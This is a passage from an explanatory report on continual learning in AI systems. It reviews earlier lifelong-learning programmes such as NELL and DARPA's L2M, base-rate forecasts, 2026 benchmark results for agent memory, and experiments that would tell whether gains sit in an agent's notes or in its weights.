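| Distillation with rehearsal | Yes, over five subjects | Mostly | Not shown; engineers supply the subjects and teachers |
| Grafting | Yes, on hard maths problems | Yes, on older maths tests | Not shown; uses about 1,000 or more solved problems |
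| Nightly training on judged attempts | For weeks, followed by decline | Uneven lessons may narrow the model's skills | Partly, with simulated customers and 30 tasks a day |
| Nested Learning (HOPE) | Promising on laboratory tests | Better than standard models | Not tested |
| SEAL | Yes, for facts from articles | No, earlier articles fade | Not shown; needs quizzes with known answers |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Yes, for facts | Mostly | Not tested |
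| Test-time training | Often discarded after each problem | Depends on whether the changes are kept | Not shown; voting needs answers that can match |
| Practice in self-built simulations | Yes, in games | Not shown for language models | Not shown; proposed for workplaces |

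## How did earlier lifelong learning programmes do against their aims?

Long before language models were sold commercially, researchers tried to build machines that keep learning for as long as they are in use. Several of their programmes published both an aim and measurements of progress towards it, so they offer a check on today's forecasts.

### Robots that reuse what they know

In the early 1990s, most researchers taught robots a single task from scratch. Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell thought this wasted the robot's experience, since a robot does all its tasks with the same body and often in the same building. In *Lifelong Robot Learning* (1995), they argued that robots had to carry knowledge from task to task to learn complicated work in a reasonable time. They tested two ways of doing this on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which learned to navigate unfamiliar rooms and to find and fetch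 an object.

*A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994) reports more detailed results from another robot, Xavier. It had sonar, a laser and a camera, chose one of seven movements every three seconds, and had to learn to reach a marked target in a laboratory. Thrun first trained a small network for each movement to predict what the sensors would register afterwards. After each attempt at the target, his program used these networks to calculate how slightly different sensor readings would have changed the outcome. It then trained Xavier's controller on the outcome and those calculations, giving the calculations less weight wherever the networks had predicted badly.

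Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with the predictive networks and fewer than 24 without them. When Thrun moved the target between attempts, it took fewer than 25 attempts with the networks and fewer than 35 without. The networks made a much bigger difference when he changed the conditions after training, for instance by blocking the path with unfamiliar obstacles. The robot then succeeded more than 90% of the time with the networks and consistently failed without them.

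Xavier learned the task in less than ten minutes of operation, not counting some 700 earlier attempts that supplied data for the predictive networks. If faster learning were the only benefit and saved ten attempts per task, Xavier would have to learn 70 tasks to make up for those attempts. Thrun got most of the data as a by-product of other experiments, and the ability to cope with new conditions probably mattered more than the speed. But he froze the predictive networks before Xavier learned to navigate, and he conceded that he had not yet studied the control of multiple tasks in practice, so Xavier had in effect learned only one task.

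Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* describes experiments on a series of picture tasks, in which a program had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Programs that started from scratch were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of those that had first studied 100 images each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drink can and a book reached about 75%. With 20 training examples, the advantage shrank to 2.4 percentage points for the best methods (90.8% against 88.4%). Earlier knowledge helped most when there were few examples to learn from, which is the usual situation in an office job.

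### NELL and the web

Mitchell went on to lead the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) at Carnegie Mellon University. It started in January 2010 and was supposed to run forever. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its two daily tasks, which were to extract more facts from the web and to learn to read better than the day before. NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each.

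NELL combined four learners that made different kinds of mistake. One looked for phrases such as "mayor of X", another searched lists and tables on web pages, a third studied the form of words, and the last inferred new facts from old ones. Each proposed candidate facts, and a central program decided which to accept as beliefs. It accepted a candidate if one learner gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several learners proposed it with less confidence. The phrase learner calculated its probability as:

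1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of accepted phrases that pointed to the candidate. Three phrases give 0.875, which is too low without support from another learner, while four give about 0.94.

NELL also had rules that some categories exclude each other. If it had classified Boston as a city, it would not accept Boston as a company, and it could use Boston as an example of something that is not a company. After every round, NELL retrained its learners on the enlarged set of beliefs. This coupling let NELL learn hundreds of functions from a handful of examples each, but it also let mistakes spread.

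In its first 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues judged a random sample of 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs accepted | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Overall, about 74% of NELL's beliefs were right, but by the last third of the run nearly half of the new ones were wrong. Some decline was inevitable, because NELL found the most frequently mentioned facts first and had to move on to obscure ones. It also trained on its own errors, and this version never withdrew a belief. In later years it correctly learned that "quarterback" is a position in a sports team, but it also classified phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions.

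Carlson and colleagues planned to have a person spend 10 to 15 minutes a day keeping NELL on track, though the 67-day run took much less. Every ten rounds, someone spent a few minutes approving the inference rules it had proposed. Over NELL's first 802 rounds, people supplied 85,088 corrections, or about 1,467 a month. That is only 2.4 a month for each category or relation, or about 14 in six months, whereas the owner of Patel's imaginary video channel would correct his editor 130 times in six months. NELL could manage on so few corrections because its categories could be used to check one another. It's hard to think of a similar check for an editor learning comic timing.

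The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported further work on NELL from October 2012 to April 2017. According to Carnegie Mellon University's final report, *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), NELL's beliefs grew from 15 million to about 120 million, though it held only about 4 million of those with high confidence. On a sample of 31 categories and relations, its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top of a ranked list, rose from 0.30 to 0.55.

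NELL got better at reading over the years, even though its accuracy had fallen in the first months. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because the early one sampled newly accepted beliefs and the later one was based on NELL's 1,000 highest-confidence beliefs in each category. Some of the later gain also came from new components that the researchers added during the contract, including one that searched the web to check proposed facts.

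NELL could still barely assess its own performance. For example, it kept looking for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them. By 2017 the researchers had worked out how to estimate its error rates from how often its components agreed, but they were still planning to build this into the system.

### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA announced a broader programme, Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), in March 2017. FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like 'biological systems'* reported that it was due to last four years, and the IEEE Signal Processing Society says it supported more than 30 research groups. Its manager, Hava Siegelmann, told DARPA (2019) that the main objective was systems that would "become increasingly expert while performing tasks" and apply old skills to new situations without forgetting what they had learned. That objective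 is close to what people now call on-the-job learning. The systems also had to respect safety limits.

The programme produced five main systems, each for a different simulated world. One drove cars and motorcycles, one flew drones, one searched the inside of buildings, one explored an open landscape and one played the strategy game StarCraft 2. Their evaluators, Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, needed measures that would work for all five. *L2Explorer* (2022), a paper on the open-landscape simulator, describes them in plain terms:

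- Performance maintenance shows how much of a task the system forgets as it learns others.
- Forward transfer shows how much experience of one task helps with another that comes later.
- Backward transfer shows how much learning a new task improves an old one.
- Performance relative to a single-task expert compares the system with one that trained only on the task in question.
- Sample efficiency compares how much experience the system and the single-task expert need to reach their best performance.

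Performance maintenance measures how much a system forgets, but not how well it learned in the first place. In a simplified example, a simulated car learns to drive in rain and scores 80 out of 100. It then learns three other tasks. Evaluators retest it in rain after each one, and it scores 76, 70 and 64. The changes from 80 are −4, −10 and −16, which average −10. A car that forgot nothing would get zero, but so would a car that scored 10 in every test because it had never learned to drive well in rain. Baker and colleagues insisted on several measures because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

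For each of five measures, the evaluators set a threshold at which a system counts as showing lifelong learning. They tested 18 configurations, and 52 of the 90 results met the threshold. Forward transfer met it in 13 of the 18 configurations, performance maintenance in only three, and the other three measures in 36 of 54 results combined. By the evaluators' standard, the systems usually carried skills forward to new tasks but usually failed to keep old skills, although keeping them had been part of the programme's main objective.

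The count doesn't measure how much the systems forgot, since one that lost a few points and one that lost nearly everything could both miss the same threshold. The evaluators also wanted systems that could keep learning indefinitely with limited memory and computing power, which no finite test can confirm. Each team built its system for one of the five worlds, none of which was a workplace. The programme gave the field a common way to measure its problem, but it did not produce a general method that an employer could use.

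### Sutton and the loss of plasticity

Rich Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning. He dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual and stopping is odd. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, sets out 12 steps of basic research for the following five to ten years, a period ending between 2027 and 2032, with no guarantee of a commercial system. The plan starts with simple systems that never stop learning and works up to agents that plan, invent their own intermediate goals and finally help other agents, including people, to think better.

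The best-known advance on the early steps came in 2024, when Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues published *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* in *Nature*. They showed that ordinary networks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. They trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. In a 2023 version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler linear network. Many of the network's units (the small elements that combine its inputs) had stopped responding or duplicated one another, so it had fewer useful units left to learn with.

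The remedy they proposed, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on. Backpropagation itself is the standard way of calculating how each weight contributed to an error. With each batch of examples, the program goes through these steps:

1. It adjusts all the weights in the ordinary way.
2. It updates a usefulness score for every unit in the network's inner layers.
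3. It excludes recently created units from replacement, so that they have time to become useful.
4. It picks the units with the lowest scores from the rest, at a very low fixed rate.
5. It gives each chosen unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its age and score.

The usefulness score is a running average:

new score = η × old score + (1 − η) × |output| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

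The constant η, for example 0.99, makes the score change slowly. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.6 and −0.2 contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and 0.1 contributes 0.03, so the program will replace it first if those values persist. If a layer has 500 units old enough to replace and the rate is one in 100,000 per update, the program replaces one unit about every 200 updates. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes those weights.

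With this change, the network went on learning new pairs of images without the decline. This matters for any system that has to work for years, because a model that never forgot anything would still do its job poorly if it could no longer learn.

But loss of plasticity is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting. The image experiment measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it still recognised the old ones. Continual backpropagation would not have stopped the toy model at the start of this report from forgetting the old task, because its first step is ordinary training, which would still have moved the weight p from 2 to 3.5.

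This makes it harder to assess the 2026 claim by Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital's summary of their interview, Sutton thinks the cure lies in the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He seems to mean more than the published algorithm. In August 2025 he presented a design called OaK, in which every weight has its own step size, a number that controls how far the weight moves at each update. The system has to learn these step sizes too, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). In the toy model, a step size near zero for p would keep it at 2 while q rose to 3, and the model would get both tasks right. It is much harder to learn from experience which of a trillion weights should stay still.

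In that talk, Sutton sorted the parts of OaK by their progress, according to notes by a blogger called galtay. Some parts seemed done. Others "would be done if we could do continual deep learning", along with learning how to learn. For others, there were plenty of ideas but no specific proposal. The claim a year or so later that forgetting is curable is consistent with this, since a problem can be solvable in principle before anyone has tested a solution.

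Sutton and Javed had left Keen Technologies, the AI company of video-game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Their target is a mind with a trillion parameters (weights) that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Oak Lab does not appear to have published a date for it. The closest is from Sutton's time at Keen, when he told The Logic that the company meant to develop fundamental algorithms that could feed into an artificially intelligent program by 2030. Meeting Oak Lab's target would not show that the system could learn a video editor's job, because the target covers size and power use but doesn't cover how many corrections the system would need.

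### What the record implies for new forecasts

On a pessimistic reading, people have worked on this problem for over three decades and have repeatedly had partial success on small tasks. Transformer also mentions some evidence that catastrophic forgetting may be worse in larger language models. Predicting a solution within two years means predicting that the next attempt will go much better than the previous ones.

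A rule usually credited to the mathematician Laplace turns a run of failures into a rough probability. If something has not happened in n years, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will happen in the next k years is:

k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Suppose success means an AI that learns any office job as well as a person does. Counting from 1995, the year of Thrun and Mitchell's paper, through 2026 gives 32 years without success. The chance of success by the end of 2032 is then 6 ÷ 39, or about 15%, compared with Patel's 50%. The chance by the end of 2028 is 2 ÷ 35, or about 6%, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%.

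One objection is that none of the earlier programmes began with a capable pretrained model. Each of the networks that chose Xavier's movements had fewer than 400 weights, and the robot had no information about the world beyond its sensor readings. NELL had to be given the fact that a drink is a kind of food. Funding has changed almost as much. Keen raised $20 million in seed funding, while Anthropic had raised nearly a thousand times as much by July 2025. On this view, the count should start no earlier than 2020, when GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. That leaves seven years without success, and the same rule then gives a 20% chance of success by the end of 2028 and 43% by the end of 2032.

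Most of the disagreement about the base rate is therefore about which year to start counting from, and the rule can't settle that. It also treats every year alike, although far more people are working on the problem now than in 1995. The rule is mainly useful for showing how much other evidence a forecast needs. Patel's 2032 forecast needs very little if the count starts in 2020. Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast needs a good deal more whichever starting year is used, and he supports it by arguing that AI will speed up AI research.

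How much a pretrained model helps depends on what limited the earlier programmes. They were already strongest at using knowledge from earlier tasks. Such knowledge raised Thrun's results on single images from 60% to 75%, and forward transfer was one of the better results of DARPA's programme. Pretraining takes the same idea much further, which is why a new language model can do useful work on its first day.

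The earlier programmes did worse at keeping old skills and detecting their own mistakes, and it is less clear that pretraining has changed this. Wang and colleagues' pretrained model had lost most of its skill with tools by the end of their self-distillation experiment. Rehearsal and ordinary reinforcement learning did much better, so forgetting may well be manageable. Getting a system to detect its own mistakes looks harder. NELL trained on its own false beliefs in 2010, and Kongsilp's models trained on their own failures in 2026. A larger model would probably catch more of these errors, but it could not infer a particular employer's unstated wishes from general knowledge.

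Sutton would reject the reply for a different reason. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. If he is right, today's developers gain much less from starting with a pretrained model than they suppose, and the longer count is fairer. His own record partly supports both sides. His group found a defect in ordinary networks and a simple fix, but its best-known experiments used networks that were tiny by commercial standards.

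All of these programmes produced prototypes that improved with experience, so their record supports a prediction that a laboratory will demonstrate continual learning next year. It does not support a prediction that the demonstrated system will soon replace a human editor, because none of the programmes produced a system that learned an ordinary job from start to finish.

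## How is learning from experience tested, and what do current systems score?

An ordinary benchmark gives a model many separate problems and discards its experience after each one. A model can therefore score well without learning from experience, as Asawa (2026) points out in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*. Suppose two AI editors each cut ten episodes. One earns 70 points out of 100 every time. The other earns 40 on its first episode and improves by five points with each one after that, finishing at 85. The editor that never improves has the higher average, 70 against 62.5, but the owner of a weekly channel would soon be better off with the editor that improves.

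A rising score doesn't prove learning either, because the later tasks may be easier. A better test is to run a system through a sequence of related tasks, then run it on the same tasks with its memory erased before each one. Any consistent difference in scores should come from experience. The tasks also have to share something that the model couldn't have learned in training. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) builds sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which solutions or evidence from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. Sequences without these planned connections revealed differences between memory designs less clearly.

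Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) observe in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that researchers usually optimise an agent once against a fixed benchmark and report the gain as if it were a stable property of the method. One successful round of tuning is little evidence that an agent can keep improving as new tasks arrive, as it would have to on the job.

### How much do current systems gain?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of tasks built around hidden patterns. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

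| Task | Length | What an agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 questions | Obscure column names and inconsistent units | Correct answers after few exploratory queries |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | A report that matches the true use of the band |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | Working fixes in few steps |
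| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | Small forecasting errors |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three computer opponents | Profit |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival | Better estimates than the study's overall average |

In the database task, the agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer after three queries earns 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 points, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The agent can save queries on later questions by remembering that the database stores electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. After question 20, the researchers change the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

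The researchers' main measure of learning is the gain, which shows how much of the possible improvement a system achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, earned 22.05 of 40 possible points on the database questions with its experience and 8.20 without it:

(22.05 − 8.20) ÷ (40 − 8.20) ≈ 43.6%

No system could reach 100% on this task without cheating, because it would have to answer every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about an unfamiliar database. The gains are useful for comparing systems, but a 25% gain doesn't mean a system learned only a quarter of what a good employee would.

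Asawa and colleagues paired five models with different kinds of memory and tested 12 combinations. The simplest kind of memory keeps the whole history in the context window. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE edits a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each continue one long conversation, which they compress as it grows. The table gives the average gain over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals, and the cost of a full run.

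| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
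| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

All 12 combinations improved on average, so current systems learn something from experience without changing their weights. The more expensive models did not learn more. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. The newest of these models dates from April 2026, so later ones may do better.

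Results varied widely between tasks. Claude Code's gain on sales forecasting was 65.1%, and agents generally learned well on radio monitoring too. On software repair, no combination gained more than about three of the 19 possible points. This fits Amodei's argument about programming, because a model can recover much of what it needs by rereading the code.

### When experience makes an agent worse

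Over 120 hands of poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) when it forgot each hand before playing the next, but only 115 when it had a notepad. Five of the 12 combinations did worse with experience than without it in poker, and seven did in the disease studies.

Some agents overreacted to their latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had recently overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score, it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast sales of 321, rising to 580 within four years. A person who had followed the shop for nine years would probably have given less weight to a single result.

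Other agents ignored experience they needed. In the fifteenth disease dataset, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the data lacked the traits that defined 28 of them. Earlier datasets had contained those traits. The agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same estimates, which scored almost nothing.

Asawa and colleagues separated the first problem after each change of conditions from the problems that followed, to see which kind of learning was weak. On the first problem an agent can use only older experience, while on later ones it also has fresh feedback. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problems, so it carried little over from the old conditions, though it adapted once it had seen the new ones. An AI editor with this weakness would adjust to a new series after a few episodes but use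 little of what it had learned on the last one.

Lessons can also interfere with one another when an agent applies them to the wrong kind of work. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested this on 12 rounds of code repair with recurring types of task. With the same stored lessons, the agent's average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved only those for the current type. This supports the idea that separate skill files, like those Paleka describes, can reduce forgetting in notes. In an ordinary job, though, the agent would first have to recognise the type of task.

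### Are separate memory tools worth adding?

Asawa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history in gain and cost, while ACE and the notepad did much worse. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored slightly higher than the full history, though the margins of error overlap. The sequences were also short enough that keeping the full history was practical, which would be harder with six months of video.

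*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compared memory tools over a longer simulated period, using a test from *MetaClaw* (2026) with 346 questions spread over 30 workdays. The agent works with files and project records under rules that change through user feedback, and each question comes with the result of the previous one. The simulation stops and restarts the agent between sessions. It also skips idle time, so a schedule of 40 calendar days took about six hours to run.

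Ten models took the test with the built-in memories of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). Under two of these, Claude Code and Hermes, the researchers also tried the models without memory and with extra memory tools. Averaging their published scores over the ten models gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Harness | No memory | Built-in memory | Mem0 added | Hindsight added | GBrain added |
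|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 48.0% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Hermes | 50.2% | 64.6% | 66.7% | 64.2% | Not tested |

Every set-up with memory beat the same model and harness without it. An added memory tool scored higher than the built-in memory in 38 of 50 comparisons, tied in one, and scored lower in 11, eight of them under Hermes. Jung and colleagues are therefore right that extra memory is unreliable. It added about six percentage points on average under Claude Code but made little difference under Hermes.

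Scores also depended on how much a model searched the transcripts of earlier sessions, which agents could do even with memory turned off. Gemini 3.7 Flash spent 7.6% of its tool calls on such searches, while no other model spent more than 1.6%. Without memory, it scored 73.4% under Hermes, beating eight of the other nine models even when they used Hermes's built-in memory. The "no memory" scores therefore include some learning from experience, so the full benefit of having a record may be larger than the table suggests.

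Ordinary software limits can look like failures to learn. On LongMemEval, a test of recall across past conversations, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 91 with Claude Code's built-in memory and 51 with Hermes's. Hermes limits its memory to a small size and rejects new facts once it is full. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised the Hermes score to 74. Better engineering could fix this problem without any advance in how models learn.

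### Projects that build on earlier work

People often learn on the job to do the next stage of a project. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 five-stage projects drawn from 89 professional roles. One begins with an outdated processor design. The agent has to work out which later bug fixes matter, explain a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check its security and write warnings for customers. An agent must pass each stage to unlock the next, and any stage it doesn't reach counts as failed.

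More than 50 professionals wrote the projects and 16,125 grading criteria, an average of 27 per stage. A separate AI grader checks the submitted work, and the agent passes only if the work meets every criterion. In one run, the agent could submit once per stage. In another, an agent that failed was told which broad category of criteria it had missed and could try again.

Claude Code with Opus 5 had the best result with a single submission per stage, passing 42.2% of the 600 stages. With feedback and another attempt, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 projects. Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2%. The median improvement across all 17 combinations of model and harness was 5.3 percentage points.

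This improvement does not measure learning across tasks, because a second attempt helps even an agent that will forget the lesson immediately afterward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that isolating learning across projects would require another run with the agent's memory reset before each project. Their best score is therefore not comparable with the 25.4% gain on Continual Learning Bench.

The low completion rates are also hard to interpret. With feedback, the median system passed the first stage in 62.5% of projects and completed all five in 8.3%. But an agent that learned nothing and had an 80% chance of passing each stage would complete 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of projects. Later stages also have longer checklists. The fifth stage averages about 37 criteria, compared with 19 in the first. An agent that met each criterion 98% of the time would pass 68% of the first-stage checklists but 47% of the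 fifth-stage checklists.

With feedback, the median chance that a system would pass the next stage of a project rose from 55% after the first stage to 80% after the fourth. This could be a sign of learning, but the projects that reached the fifth stage were probably the ones that suited the system best.

Grading errors add some uncertainty. The AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent and evenly spread, about 58% of 27-item checklists would contain at least one. Wrongly marking a single item as failed can end a project. The errors probably cluster in doubtful cases, which would make the problem smaller.

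Scores depend heavily on the choice of harness. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of the stages with feedback under Hermes and 16.8% under OpenClaw, another harness. Newer models did not always do better. In a separate comparison under Hermes, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% and its predecessor passed 33.7%. Hammond and Mowshowitz argue that frequent new models reduce the need for continual learning, but this comparison suggests that a company should test a new model on its own work before switching.

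### How close are these tests to an ordinary job?

MetaClaw covers 30 workdays, far fewer than the six months in Patel's example, and its agent gets unusually good feedback. The agent receives a verdict on nearly all of its 346 answers, whereas the owner of the video channel would make about 30 corrections in the same period. The disease studies on Continual Learning Bench are closer to a job with poor feedback, since the agent gets no information about its score between datasets. Agents learned least on this task, though misleading patterns in the data also made it difficult.

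Similar tests cover other kinds of work. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares how well agents perform a task in simulated surroundings with and without practice on simpler versions of it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning projects and measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how well it finishes.

Neither Continual Learning Bench nor the Continual Learning Exam includes scores for people doing the same sequences. The professionals who reviewed or wrote the tasks judged them learnable, but they already knew their fields, so their judgement doesn't show how quickly a new employee would learn the tasks. A new employee might misread the bed-frame sales too, and might take weeks to learn the database. Without human scores, the results can't show how close AI is to meeting Patel's criterion.

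The AGI Score used in Khoja's forecast has a human standard, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on its memory part. Small improvements between models don't show up when the scores are zero, and such scores are difficult to compare with later tests of whole systems. For example, GPT-5.4 in Claude Code scored 40.5% on the MetaClaw questions without memory and 50.3% with the built-in memory. An employer would benefit from that improvement even if the model itself had retained nothing.

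There is much less evidence about systems that change their weights. Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested any, and the Continual Learning Exam kept all weights frozen. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test that covers both kinds of system, using recent news, changes to programming tools and users' changing preferences. Besides repeating a new fact, a system must replace outdated beliefs, combine the fact with older knowledge, use it when a question only hints at it and recognise what it still doesn't know. The paper reports systematic failures both in systems that looked information up and in those that trained on it.

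Jung and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion weights on the first 20 days of MetaClaw and tested it on the remaining 10. A larger model with access to the corrections acted as its teacher. Accuracy on the later days rose in all six set-ups, but only three of the increases were statistically significant. In five set-ups, the increase was between 7.6 and 11.8 percentage points. The best result was 21.8%, up from 10.1%.

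The model learned, in part, to keep better notes. With Hindsight under Hermes, the share of its notes that recorded why a fact was worth keeping rose from 1.1% to 19.6%. Training the weights may therefore make memory scaffolding more useful. But the researchers did this training in a separate stage, with repeated passes over the same 20 days, and the model did not update itself as it worked.

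## Which signs would separate learning in the model from better memory tools?

When an AI worker gets better at its job, the employer usually can't see what has changed. The lessons may be in the context window of a long session, in stored notes or in the weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, counts all three as levels of continual learning and points out that one system can combine them. Knoche's Manifold question counts only learning in the weights, so resolving it requires distinguishing that from the other two. A few simple experiments would be enough in most cases.

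### Taking the notes away

Suppose a building firm gives an AI clerk every invoice that doesn't match an order. A job succeeds if the finance manager accepts the clerk's decision. The clerk's success rate rises from 40% to 70% over the first 100 jobs. The firm then switches off the clerk's notes, starts a new session to empty the context window, and tests the clerk on similar invoices.

If success falls to 42%, the share of the gain that depended on the notes is:

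(70 − 42) ÷ (70 − 40) = 28 ÷ 30 ≈ 93%

Nearly all of the gain was in the notes. If success stays at 68%, the share is 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%, and nearly all of the gain was in the model. With 100 test jobs in each condition, the margin of error on the drop is about 13 percentage points. That is small enough to tell 42% from 68%, but too large to show whether a two-point drop is more than chance.

The firm can find this out by stopping the agent from reading its old notes, without destroying six months of them, and can reverse the change the same afternoon. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from stopping the agent from writing new notes and from clearing the store. Undoing changes to the weights requires restoring them as they were before the job began, which usually only the supplier can do.

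A result of 68% could have other causes. The clerk may have found its lessons elsewhere, such as in old transcripts or in comments it left in the accounting system. The supplier may also have released a better model during those 100 jobs, which would have improved every customer's clerk. The firm can test for this by running a fresh copy of the current release on the same invoices, with the same tools and the same amount of computation. If the fresh copy also gets 68%, the clerk's own experience contributed little to the result.

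Taking the notes away can also make a model look worse than it is. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a common way to move a skill file into the weights, in which the model works with the file in view and then trains on records of that work with the file removed. Some sentences in those records make sense only to a reader who can see the file, so the paper's method rewrites them or leaves them out of the training. A model trained on the unedited records might keep citing a rule it can no longer read.

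Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model learned on the job. *SIRI* (2026) trains an agent using a bank of skills and then discards the bank. The agent works without notes by design, but it was trained before anyone put it to use. Learning on the job would require the clerk's weights to change because of the clerk's own invoices.

### Giving the notes to a fresh copy

The firm can also run the reverse test, giving the clerk's notes to a copy of the model that has never worked there. Together, the two tests can separate cases that would look the same on either one alone. In each row below, a fresh copy without notes scores 40% and the experienced clerk with its notes scores 70%.

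| Fresh copy with the notes | Experienced clerk without the notes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 42% | The notes hold the lessons |
| 42% | 68% | The model holds the lessons |
| 68% | 68% | Each holds much the same lessons |
| 45% | 45% | Most of the gain needs both |

In the bottom row, the notes and the experienced model each add five points on their own, and the other 20 points of the gain appear only when the firm combines them. This could happen if training taught the clerk how to write and use notes, as it partly did in Jung and colleagues' experiment. A firm that tested only by removing the notes would wrongly credit them with 25 of the 30 points. In the row with two scores of 68%, the same test would wrongly suggest that the notes were nearly worthless, although a newcomer could do the job from them.

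If the weights never changed, an experienced AI clerk without its notes is the same as a fresh copy. Any real difference between the two then means that the experienced clerk is still getting information from some other store.

A fresh copy may fail even with good notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* breaks the use of memory into four steps: keeping the lesson, finding it, using it and doing better as a result. If the fresh copy gets 42% because its search never returned the right file, the problem is the search. The firm can check this by pasting the relevant note into the context window.

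### Tasks that the notes don't mention

Neither test shows what kind of thing the clerk learned. To find out, the firm needs related tasks whose answers appear neither in the notes nor in the first 100 jobs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three levels of difficulty. For the clerk, these might be another invoice from the same supplier, an invoice from a new supplier, and a disputed expense claim that calls for the same checking habits.

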